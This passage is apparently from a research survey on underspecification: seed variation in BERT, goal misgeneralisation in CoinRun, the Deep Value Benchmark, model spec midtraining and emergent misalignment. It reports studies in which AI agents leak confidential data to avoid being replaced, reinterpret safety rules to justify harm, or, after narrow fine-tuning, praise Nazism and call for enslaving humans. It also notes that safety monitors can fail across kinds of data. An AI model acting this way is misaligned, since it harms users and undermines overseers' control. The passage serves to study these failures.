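| Relative clause | The actors saw the author who the judge advised. / The author saw the judge. | 9% | 33% | 67% |
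| Conjunction | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. / The athlete saw the judge. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor. / The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The copies had the same training examples and nearly the same score, yet one got every swapped pair wrong and another got two thirds right. Even the best copies were far from handling the grammar reliably. Other results varied less across copies. All 100 failed on the passive, and performance on the other five main categories of HANS was fairly consistent.

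McCoy and colleagues suggest that many settings of the weights give equally low error, and that the starting weights and the order of examples determine which one a copy reaches. To reduce the variation between copies, they propose stronger inductive biases or training data that cover more constructions. They also guessed that repeating the pre-training would increase the variation. D'Amour and colleagues repeated it and found that the pre-training and fine-tuning seeds both affected HANS scores, while held-out scores stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%. The rank correlation between held-out and HANS scores was 0.07. Held-out scores had a correlation of about 0.4 with scores on tests with added spelling errors, so they are somewhat informative about some shifts.

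*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up by Juneja and colleagues to this experiment. They found that copies that did well on the word-overlap pairs lay in a separate "basin", a region of weight settings with low error, from copies that did badly. This suggests that the copies had reached distinct solutions rather than variations on a single one.

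### Equal accuracy, different decisions

Copies can also disagree on ordinary test cases. If two models each get a share e of cases wrong, they disagree on at most 2e of them, when they have no errors in common. The two housing models, each with 200 errors in 10,000 complaints, disagree on 392 complaints out of a possible 400. McCoy's copies had more errors in common. Each was wrong on about 16% of cases, so two copies could have disagreed on about 32%, but on average they disagreed on 6.9%. Two ResNet copies disagreed on an average of 16% of cases, out of a possible 48%.

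A "Rashomon set" contains all models of a given type whose error is below some threshold. Predictive multiplicity means that models in the set make conflicting predictions on familiar data. Teney and colleagues reserve "underspecification" for differences on shifted data.

Multiplicity matters most to the people a model makes decisions about. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that small variations in the training of medical models changed predictions for individual patients, although overall performance was statistically indistinguishable. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) measures how much the overall score varies between copies of a language model and how often the copies agree on individual inputs. Changing the prompt can have a similar effect without retraining. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) uses "prompt multiplicity" for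 cases in which differently structured prompts give similar average accuracy but different answers to individual questions.

Retraining with different seeds finds only some of the models that would fit the data. Teney and colleagues instead trained several models together and penalised them for relying on the same features. Three models trained this way to answer questions about images gave identical answers on most training and held-out examples but relied on different parts of the image. Ordinary retraining might never have produced all three.

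### Do familiar and shifted scores rise together?

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, give reason to think that held-out scores are more useful than these experiments suggest. They trained more than 3,000 models of many types and plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on familiar data. Models usually did worse on shifted data, but by a predictable amount, because the points often lay close to a straight line once the axes were rescaled. For 1,060 models tested on a re-creation of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the line accounted for 99.5% of the variation. For satellite images from later years, it accounted for 98.4%, even though the shifted score was accuracy in the worst region.

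This is compatible with the results from repeated training. Miller's models had widely different held-out scores, and a model that did much better on familiar data usually did better on shifted data too. D'Amour and colleagues compare copies with almost equal held-out scores. The line would predict almost equal shifted scores for these copies, so the differences between them are variation around the line. The developer of a weak model can reasonably expect a better held-out score to help in new conditions, but held-out scores don't help a developer choose between two models that both score 98%.

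Miller and colleagues also explain when to expect a line. In their mathematical model, a linear classifier uses d features and the data shift partly in a random direction. The classifier's distance from the line is then at most proportional to 1/√d, because with many features a random direction is unlikely to affect one classifier much more than another. The proof requires the direction of the shift to be unrelated to the classifier. The housing office's change to text messages doesn't meet this condition, because it increases the kind of complaint on which the two rules disagree.

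Miller and colleagues also report exceptions to the straight-line relationship between accuracy on familiar and new data. In a task of finding tumours in tissue images, models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored from about 50% (chance level) to 95% on a new hospital. The variation remained when they averaged each model's results over ten training runs, so the random seed alone doesn't explain it. On CIFAR-10 images with random noise added independently to every pixel, the line accounted for only 44% of the variation. This rose to 93% when the noise had the same statistical pattern as the images.

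Later work found cases where the relation reverses. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) shows that better performance on shifted data sometimes requires accepting a lower familiar score. In those cases, a researcher who keeps only the models with the best familiar scores will discard the best ones for shifted data, and may never notice the inverse relation. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) traces some reversals to noisy data combined with "nuisance" features, which are irrelevant to the task. Shortcuts can contribute by overshadowing the more complex features that the intended rule needs.

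*ODP-Bench* (2025) tested methods for predicting how well a model will do on shifted data. The methods failed when the data contained subgroups in which a misleading feature was strongly associated with the label, but not when the subgroups lacked such associations. This is a problem for bias testing, because a link between gender and occupation in the training data is an association of this kind.

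### Newer language models

BERT is small and old by current standards, and judging whether one sentence follows from another is not a test of values. The evidence on newer models is more mixed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 saved versions of language models, fine-tuned from two base models on two datasets. Harmfulness scores differed between models trained on the same data with the same settings but different seeds. They also changed with the length of training and with how much randomness was allowed in the model's answers. The differences between seeds establish underspecification in D'Amour's sense only if the models also did equally well at the task they were fine-tuned for.

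Results also depend on the choice of test. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports on a version of Llama, Meta's family of language models, fine-tuned on school mathematics problems. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers far less often than the original on one safety benchmark, but more often on another. A large spread between seeds on a single benchmark may therefore be weak evidence about safety in general.

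*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) studied cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgement like those found in people. Across three seeds, bias scores varied moderately, slightly more than scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test. In over two thirds of cases, combining the seeds either preserved the direction of the original model's bias or gave no significant difference. This suggests the seed often changes the strength of a bias without reversing it. *PolyPythias* (2025) repeated pre-training, the more expensive stage, in fifty runs and found language modelling largely stable. The BERT experiments showed that models with stable scores of this kind can still differ in their gender associations.

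Two studies from 2026 found little variation between training runs. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) measured how fine-tuning changed Llama's internal representations of social groups. The average change was 0.291 on one dataset and −0.051 on another, and the standard deviation across three seeds was only 0.003 on both. However, similar internal measurements don't guarantee similar answers.

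*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) studies models that become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. The researchers varied the learning schedule, looking for a run that fitted the narrow data equally well but did less harm elsewhere, and found no strong example. The harm in this case seems to depend more on the data and the original model than on arbitrary details of training, though other changes to the procedure might have produced a better-behaved model.

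For current models, there is reasonable evidence that the seed affects measured safety and bias, but not that it routinely produces models with opposite values. Three seeds are too few to find rare outcomes, and average scores can hide large differences. For example, the 50-point spread in McCoy's experiment appeared in one of six categories. If the other five had not varied at all, the spread in the average score would have been about 8 points. A comparable experiment on values would need many copies of a current model with equal scores on their main task, and a separate score for each kind of value conflict.

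### Which rule a copy follows

Repeated training can show that the data and the procedure do not fully determine a behaviour, but it cannot show which rule a particular copy has learned. A copy that gets 66% of the swapped sentences right may understand subjects and objects imperfectly, or it may follow a shortcut that works for many of those sentences. A copy that shows a weak link between gender and occupation in one set of sentences may still treat men and women differently in other sentences.

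Agreement between copies doesn't show which rule they learned either. McCoy's 100 copies agreed almost perfectly on passive sentences. They were at least 99% correct when word overlap gave the right answer and at most 4% correct when it gave the wrong one. A developer who tested only the first kind of sentence would have seen the copies agree and concluded that they all understood the passive.

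## Planted ambiguity: training data that fit two rules

To test which of two features a model follows, researchers can make the features coincide in training and separate them in the test. The model then gives one answer to each test case if it follows the first feature and a different answer if it follows the second. The small network that told stars from moons by their location failed a test of this kind. The method compares only the features the researchers thought of, so a model may still be following another one.

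### Waterbirds

In 2019, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues built a widely used example, called Waterbirds, by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. They trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of the landbirds have land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land.

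An ordinary network averaged about 97% accuracy but classified only about 60% of the waterbirds on land correctly. That group counts for 1.2% of the average and so hardly affects it, which is why researchers who use Waterbirds also report the accuracy on the lowest-scoring group, or "worst-group accuracy". A network that used only the background would have misclassified every waterbird on land, so this one was also using the bird. Worst-group accuracy shows how much harm a shortcut does, but a score between 0% and 100% usually means that the network used a mixture of rules.

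### The coin at the end of the level

An agent, meaning a system that takes actions, can take a long series of skilful actions towards the wrong goal if it has learned the wrong rule. Reinforcement learning trains agents by giving them a numerical reward for what they achieve. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used this method to train agents on CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so an agent earned the same reward whether it followed the rule "get the coin" or "go right".

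The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agents still got past the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin. This happened with several random seeds, so the learner's inductive bias, rather than chance, seems to have determined which rule the agents learned.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. In new conditions, an agent keeps its capabilities but pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded. They distinguish this from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. They consider goal misgeneralisation potentially more dangerous, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can cause harm that an incapable one could not.

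"Goal" here describes behaviour. The formal definition compares two explanations of an agent's path, one in which it is heading for a target and one in which it follows a fixed pattern of responses. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new conditions and the first explanation fits its path better. In a small grid world, the researchers could compute how well each explanation fit. One agent reliably walked to the square where the target used to be, and the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was goal-directed. Another had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point moved, and its probability was 0.07. The computation is impractical for a game as complex as CoinRun, so there the researchers diagnose goal misgeneralisation by watching what the agents do.

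A success rate alone would have been a poor guide to what the agent had learned. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, and the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference is weak evidence that the standard agent had partly learned to seek the coin, since an agent that runs to the right will often hit it by accident. The paper suggests that the difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

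"Go right" is also an approximate description of what the system had learned. The agents had two parts, an "actor" that chooses moves and a "critic" that estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic's estimates were highest at the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the actor kept moving right and went through it in all 114 trials in which it got that far, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The coin, the wall and the right-hand side coincided in training, and the critic had learned to value the wall while the actor had learned to move right.

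Training cases that separate the features can fix this, and a few may be enough. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents pursued it far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level in training was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. A similar remedy worked less well in a maze game, where the agent had learned to go to the top right corner instead of to a piece of cheese. The researchers placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner and gradually enlarged the region, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

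In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line. When the researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training data fit both goals equally well, so this is goal misgeneralisation if the developers wanted lines and correct generalisation if they wanted yellow things.

### The Deep Value Benchmark

Since 2025, researchers have planted ambiguities of this kind in data about what people value. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who always picks doctors who take time to explain the options, all of whom happen to be family doctors. From these choices, an assistant could learn to recommend any doctor who explains well, or it could learn to recommend family doctors and steer the patient away from specialists who would have suited them.

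Each item in the benchmark describes a user who chooses between two AI tools, and each tool combines a value with a style. The values are six moral duties adapted from the philosopher W. D. Ross (such as honesty and not harming others) and five social values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz (such as security and tradition). GPT-4o proposed pairs of opposite styles, such as formal and informal address, and the researchers kept 20 pairs that crowdworkers had rated as shallow, evenly liked and widely applicable.

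Write v₁ and v₂ for the two values and s₁ and s₂ for the two styles. In every example, the user prefers (v₁, s₁) to (v₂, s₂). The test question then offers (v₁, s₂) against (v₂, s₁) and asks which the user would be more likely to choose. The deep value generalisation rate, or DVGR, is the share of the K test questions on which the model picks the option with the preferred value:

DVGR = (number of predictions equal to (v₁, s₂)) / K

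A model that always follows the value scores 1, one that always follows the style scores 0, and guessing gives 0.5.

Ashkinaze and colleagues drew 50 combinations of values and styles for each of eight settings, including healthcare, finance and law. For each of the 400 combinations, they wrote ten prompts with 5 examples (4 in the results and the sample item), ten with 20 and ten with 40, each with one test question. That makes 12,000 prompts for each of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The models saw the examples only in the prompt.

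The mean DVGR was 0.30, and every model scored significantly below 0.5. The number of examples made almost no difference, with rates of 0.31, 0.30 and 0.30. This fits the compression theory of Marty and colleagues, in which more data cannot change which of two rules a model favours if both predict the examples equally well.

The researchers tried two other prompts on a sample of 1,302 test questions. One asked the model to reason step by step before answering. The other told it to follow the user's underlying values when they conflicted with shallow preferences.

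| Model, from highest to lowest DVGR | Ordinary prompt | Told to follow values | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
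| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| All models | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

Reasoning lowered the rate, apparently because the models' written rationales often mentioned the style. The explicit instruction raised it by three percentage points on average. All nine models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

In three of five comparisons within a model family, the smaller model had the higher DVGR. Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that scale does not help. But a weaker model may guess more often, and guessing pulls the score up towards 0.5. If a model follows the style whenever it does not guess, its DVGR is half its rate of guessing. Llama 3 8B would then have scored higher than Llama 3 70B (0.37 against 0.24) without ever following a value, because it guessed on 74% of questions and the larger model on 48%.

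If each model picked the value option on a random 30% of questions, two models would agree on about 58% of them (0.3² + 0.7²). They agreed on 74%, so guessing alone can't explain their choices, and something in the questions must have led different models to the same answers. The value at stake explained part of the agreement. The models picked the value option at a rate of 0.51 when the preferred value was tradition and 0.42 when it was universalism (concern for everyone's welfare), and the rate was lowest for honesty and self-improvement. In an exploratory analysis, the models tended to follow values that they themselves rated as distinctive and unpopular. A shared habit of picking the first option could also explain some of the agreement.

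### One item

Ashkinaze and colleagues print a sample item about a lawyer choosing an AI assistant. In all four examples, the user picks the assistant that avoids causing harm and gives frequent updates over one that corrects past errors and gives updates only when necessary. The test question swaps the update styles, so the assistant that avoids causing harm now gives updates only when necessary.

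| | Value | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen in every example | Avoid harm | Frequent feedback |
| Rejected in every example | Correct past errors | Feedback only when necessary |
| Test, option A | Avoid harm | Feedback only when necessary |
| Test, option B | Correct past errors | Frequent feedback |

Option A counts as following the value and option B as following the style. The two are easy to tell apart in the table, but less so in the wording of the item. One of the chosen assistants keeps the user informed "to prevent potential issues", and another's transparency may help to head off problems. Somebody who cares about avoiding harm could therefore want frequent updates for that reason. Option B also looks for potential errors in the team's messages, which is close to preventing harm. A person could pick option B and justify the choice by the user's values.

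The researchers checked their items with people. Crowdworkers who were told which combinations of value and style to look for matched them to the right options in 98% of trials. When other crowdworkers were told which value a user preferred, they predicted the expected choice in 91% of trials, and language models did so in 95%. But in both checks, the option with the preferred value also had the preferred style, as in the original pairings. The checks show that people and models can recognise a value once somebody has named it. Ashkinaze and colleagues report no human score on the main task, in which the reader must infer the value from the examples and then choose it over the style, so it is unclear how far below human performance 0.30 is.

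### Is following the style a mistake?

By the data alone, it is not. Suppose that the user is choosing either by value or by style. The odds after seeing the examples are

odds after = odds before × (probability of the examples if the user goes by value) / (probability of the examples if the user goes by style)

Both explanations predict every choice in the examples, so the fraction is 1 and the odds do not change, however many examples there are. The DVGR therefore measures the model's prior assumptions. The data for the two-weight model in the theory section were ambiguous in the same way, because any weights that added up to 1 fitted them. Ashkinaze and colleagues partly accept this, since they describe their test as one of inductive biases and concede that predicting the value option is not always reasonable.

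A model can have a low DVGR without making a strong assumption. If it always gives the likelier answer, its DVGR is 0 whether it puts the probability that the user goes by style at 55% or 99%. Asking the models for probabilities would distinguish these cases.

Also, the task is to predict the user's choice, so the benchmark bears on whether an assistant would understand the person it works for. The answer is weak evidence of the model's own values. A model could be completely honest and still predict that this lawyer likes frequent updates.

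Ashkinaze and colleagues use the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea of second-order desires to argue for favouring deep values over shallow preferences. A deep value is something people want to want when they reflect on it, such as being just, while a shallow preference is something they happen to want, such as one accent over another. Values are also more central to a person's identity, and people who disagree about them tend to think someone is at fault. An assistant that acts for someone should therefore serve what that person would endorse on reflection.

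This argument is about how an assistant ought to act, and it doesn't make the value the better prediction. The patient in the doctor example seems to support the value reading only because Ashkinaze and colleagues tell us that the patient chose family doctors by coincidence. If the patient had wanted a family doctor and the long explanations had been the coincidence, the same choices would call for the opposite recommendation.

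A better reason to lean towards the value is that violating it may be worse than getting the style wrong. Suppose it is ten times as bad, and let p be the probability that the user goes by value. Serving the value is then the better policy whenever 10p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 1/11 (about 9%). A sensible assistant could therefore expect the user to go by style and still protect the value. The benchmark would record that assistant as following the style, because it tests only which choice the assistant thinks the user is more likely to make.

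The prompt with the explicit instruction removes most of this defence by telling the model to go by values, yet the DVGR was still only 0.33. Either the models could not tell which attribute was the value, or they could but gave it too little weight. Ashkinaze and colleagues favour the first explanation, because the models did well when someone named the value for them. Items like the lawyer's, in which the style serves the value, would also lower the rate. Even so, 0.33 is well below chance, so the models were going by style on many of these questions, and the instruction hardly changed that.

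### The same demonstrations, different reasons

If prior assumptions determine which of two rules a model learns, changing those assumptions should change the rule even when the examples stay the same. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested this on a model's preferences in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, on identical conversations in which the assistant states preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could reflect a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or no wider value at all.

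Before the fine-tuning, Li and colleagues trained each copy on synthetic documents that discuss a specification of how the model should behave, a stage they call model spec midtraining. One copy's specification attributed the cheese preferences to affordability, and the other's to pro-American values. After the fine-tuning, the first copy preferred more affordable items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, which do not come up in the cheese conversations. The second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The researchers repeated the training with four seeds.

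The cheese conversations contributed to the value each copy showed, although they could not have determined that value on their own. Li and colleagues also tested models that were trained on the documents and given general instruction training but no cheese conversations. These models showed the value less strongly than models trained on both.

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports an even simpler case, in which a model was trained on mathematics questions whose worked solutions end with the answer in a box. The data fit both "box the answers to mathematics questions" and "box all answers". When trained on the examples alone, the model mostly did not box its answers to questions about gifts or facts. When the training responses also included a written reason, "I put my final answer in a box", the model was much more likely to box answers of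 every kind. The sentence mentions no subject, so it fits the broad rule better than the narrow one. Supplying it at the start of a response also makes boxing more likely, so some of the effect may come from the model continuing in line with what it has just written.

Li and colleagues also tested their method on a more serious problem. A model working as a company's email agent discovers that the company may replace it, and can prevent this by harmful means, such as leaking confidential data. The fine-tuning data contained only short conversations, so these situations were new. The specification explained, among other things, why fear of being shut down can distort judgement. Midtraining followed by fine-tuning cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in its Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on conversations that included written reasoning, without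 the midtraining, left the rates at 48% and 14%.

The full method's advantage can disappear with enough fine-tuning data. Li and colleagues varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. On Qwen3-32B, fine-tuning with written reasoning eventually did as well as the full method, with both close to zero harmful actions. More demonstrations can sometimes substitute for stated reasons, presumably because fewer rival rules are consistent with a larger set. Each point in this comparison came from a single training run, and a test on which both methods score near zero cannot show whether one is still better.

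Li and colleagues wrote three specifications around the same five rules to find out what kind of explanation helps. One gave only the rules, another added the values and reasons behind them, and the third instead added detailed subrules and was about as long as the second. Both longer versions reduced harmful behaviour compared with the bare rules. The clearest difference between them was in what the researchers call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful action.

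| Specification | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

Reasons did better than subrules of the same length on both models, although the gap on Qwen3-32B was small. The three versions had equal amounts of training data, which is a looser control than in the cheese experiment, where the conversations were identical.

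### How well the effect lasts

Commercial models go through much more training after this stage, and the evidence on whether taught values survive it is mixed. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a test on a model similar to o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. One copy trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose to behave well, another on the same number about AIs that choose to behave badly, and a third on neither set. All three then trained on mathematics, coding and reasoning.

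The copies differed in the expected order on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. The difference mostly disappeared in more realistic conversations, where the copy trained on bad behaviour sometimes did better than the copy trained on good behaviour. In tests where the model acted as an agent, the average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly.

The OpenAI result suggests that reading about good behaviour isn't enough on its own, but it doesn't contradict the cheese experiment. OpenAI's documents were stories about AIs in general, whereas Li and colleagues used explanations of a particular set of demonstrations. OpenAI also left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so there were no demonstrations of good behaviour for the documents to explain. In Li and colleagues' own tests, midtraining without fine-tuning fell far short of combining the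 two.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found that the advantage from their value documents disappeared after 5,000 samples of unrelated instruction training. In an informal research update, a Google DeepMind team reports adapting Li and colleagues' method to Gemini 3 Flash. Midtraining improved results on most of the team's safety tests, but only after weeks of failed attempts, some of which badly damaged the model's general abilities. Early versions could list the intended values when asked, so they would have passed a test that asks a model to state its principles, but they did not reliably act on those values in conversation.

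### Rules that spread too far

The DeepMind team also introduced an ambiguity by accident. They wanted the model to ask for clarification when a question was unclear, so they generated examples in which it did. Because every question in those examples was unclear, they fitted the rule "always ask for clarification" just as well. The model learned to ask every time, even in reply to "What is 1+1?".

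In both the boxing experiment and the Gemini case, the training examples showed a behaviour in only one kind of situation, and the data left open whether it belonged elsewhere. The boxing model kept the behaviour to mathematics, while Gemini extended it to everything. A developer who knew only one of these results would probably have predicted the other wrongly. When a behaviour spreads beyond the situations in its training examples, the effect is much more serious in emergent misalignment, where those narrow examples are harmful.

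Each clarification example was reasonable by itself, so a reviewer who checked them one at a time would have approved them all. To catch such patterns before training, the DeepMind team now has a language model read large batches of the data together and look for habits that recur too often. In one dataset, it found too many responses that opened by validating the user's feelings.

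## Narrow training: effects outside the training task

The Gemini model that asked for clarification of "What is 1+1?" had applied a harmless habit too widely. To find out how far a harmful habit can spread, researchers fine-tune a model on one narrow kind of bad example, confirm on held-out examples that it has learned the task, and then question it about something else. They usually give another copy the same training with good examples. If only the copy trained on bad examples misbehaves outside the training task, the bad examples are the cause, not fine-tuning itself.

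### Insecure code

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each task, a user asks for help with code and the assistant replies, without comment, with code that contains a security flaw. The requests never mention security. After this training, the model wrote insecure code on more than 80% of held-out coding tasks, while the original GPT-4o rarely did.

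The researchers then asked eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A second model judged each answer for harm and coherence, and the researchers discarded the incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers 20% of the time, while the original never did. Some answers praised Nazi ideology or called for AI systems to enslave humans. The rate of harmful answers was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model, and close to zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

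Two of the rules that fit the 6,000 examples are "put flaws in code" and "harm the user". Writing flawed code on the held-out tasks fits both rules, so the score of over 80% didn't show what the model would do outside coding. There, it didn't follow the broader rule consistently. Four in five of its answers were not harmful, and it usually still refused openly harmful requests.

Betley and colleagues conclude that stopping training early is not a simple way to let a model learn the task without the harm spreading beyond it. They tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B every ten steps during training. The copies trained on secure and insecure code began to differ in misalignment after about 40 steps, while performance on the coding task was still improving.

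### What the data imply about the assistant

Betley and colleagues compared the insecure-code model with models trained on three other datasets.

| Training data | What the user asks for | What the assistant supplies | Harmful answers elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Help with code | Code with a security flaw | 20% |
| Secure code | Help with code | Sound code | No similar effect |
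| Insecure code on request | Code with a flaw, for example for teaching | The same flawed code | No similar effect |
| "Jailbreak" data | Something harmful | What the user asked for | No similar effect |

The comparison between the two insecure-code datasets is the most informative, because the assistant's code is the same in both and only the request differs. Training a model to write flawed code is therefore not enough to make it behave harmfully on other tasks. Betley and colleagues suggest that the cause is the assistant's apparent intent in the data, since slipping flaws into code for an unsuspecting user seems malicious.

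The result doesn't require the model to represent anyone's intentions, though. When the user asks for flawed code, the rule "do what the user asks" fits every example, so training has little to change in a model that has already learned to be helpful. When the user doesn't ask for flawed code, the rule fits none of the examples, so training has to replace it.

Other datasets fit the idea of implied intent less well. Training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports recommendations led models to give harmful answers in up to 40% of cases, and all three datasets show an assistant failing someone who came for help. But researchers have also induced emergent misalignment by training models on harmless, unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos.

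*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites another example from *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), in which each training sample is innocuous but the facts together imply a persona. A model can evidently generalise from a pattern across its examples that no single example shows. As with Gemini's clarification data, checking the samples one by one would miss the pattern.

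### A persona or a simpler rule

In pre-training, a language model learns to continue text by many kinds of writers, including malicious ones. One explanation of emergent misalignment is that fine-tuning on bad examples strengthens a malicious persona, which then also influences the model's answers on other subjects. Betley and colleagues review the evidence for this. One team used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's internal activity into features, and found that training on insecure code strengthened a "toxic persona" feature. The feature was then active on questions unrelated to coding.

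Another team computed "persona vectors". They ran a model with an instruction to be evil and again with an instruction to be kind, then subtracted the average internal activity in one condition from that in the other. Adding or subtracting the resulting vector while the model runs changes how much misalignment it shows. This intervention provides better evidence than a correlation, but a vector that separates evil text from kind text might change the amount of harmful output regardless of what caused that output.

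Differences in behaviour also count against the idea that these models share a single evil persona. Domingues and colleagues note that earlier work found that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice tend to recommend harmful things directly. If the models shared a persona, they should have behaved more alike.

A different explanation is that the general rule is easier to learn than the narrow one. "Give bad advice" is shorter than "give bad advice about medicine and good advice about everything else", so a simplicity bias would favour it. Soligo and colleagues make this argument in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026). A blog post, Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), reports that they found the general solution fitted the training data with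 lower error and was less affected by small disturbances. The blog post is weak evidence for these details, but they are consistent with the failed search for a less harmful learning schedule in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*.

Simplicity explains why harm spreads, but not why it usually affects only some answers. If GPT-4o had adopted the general rule, far more than 20% of its answers should have been harmful. The explanations are compatible, because strengthening a persona that already exists in the network may be the easiest change that fits the data, and the implied intent may determine which persona is strengthened. Domingues and colleagues point out that each explanation is based on different models, data and training methods, so nobody can yet test them against one another.

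### Distance from the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the harm spreads in a predictable way, to questions that the original model represents as similar to the training data. They took 822 questions that people had put to chatbots and that a model could plausibly answer harmfully. For each one they recorded the original model's internal activity h, a long list of numbers, and compared it with the average activity c on the prompts used for training:

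distance = 1 − cos(h, c)

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The team then fine-tuned the model and had another model score its answers for harm from 0 to 100. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, so answers tended to be less harmful when questions were further from the training data. Before fine-tuning, the average correlation was −0.07.

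These figures make the prediction look more precise than it is. The team sorted the questions by distance and correlated averages over groups of up to 20 questions, which removes most of the variation between individual questions. They also report the layer that gave the best result, although many other layers showed the same pattern. On three of the four datasets, questions close to the training data were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. The insecure-code dataset did not have this problem, so that dataset gives the cleanest support.

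The format of the training examples also affected misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as small computer programs with the same content, and rewrote insecure code as conversations in which a user asks for advice. The advice format led to more misalignment, and the code format lowered the rate by 52.5% on average. Betley and colleagues had found that the format of the test questions also had an effect. When they asked for answers laid out as Python code, every model trained on insecure code gave harmful answers more often, including models that had seemed unaffected. A developer who fine-tunes a model on code and tests it only in ordinary conversation could therefore miss the misalignment.

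Earlier work had found that the internal direction associated with misalignment was nearly the same in models trained on different bad data, with cosines mostly above 0.8. Li, Dai and colleagues confirmed this for datasets in similar formats. In Olmo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the cosine between the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice was 0.77, but between bad medical advice and insecure code it was −0.04. They then tried to repair the copy of Olmo trained on bad medical advice, which gave harmful answers 4.5% of the time. Removing that copy's own direction cut the rate to 1.3%, while removing the direction from the insecure-code copy raised it to 15.3%. A safety monitor built on one kind of bad data may therefore be useless or even counterproductive on another.

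They also use distance to argue against the persona explanation. If fine-tuning gave a model a general evil persona, the model should behave like one instructed to be evil or shown eight examples of evil answers in its prompt. The table gives the correlation between distance and harm for each method on a broader set of questions.

| | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Olmo-3.1-32B | Gemma-3-27B |
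|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on insecure code | −0.86 | −0.64 | −0.65 | −0.84 |
| Instructed to be evil | −0.08 | −0.28 | −0.66 | +0.69 |
| Shown evil answers | +0.23 | −0.01 | +0.77 | +0.72 |

The fine-tuned models show the pattern every time, but the prompted models do not. On Olmo, prompting produced the same correlation as fine-tuning, but Gemma's correlation went the other way, so the average of −0.08 for prompted models does not reflect the Olmo result. The results rule out a persona that is equally active everywhere, but not one that becomes more active as a question gets closer to the training data.

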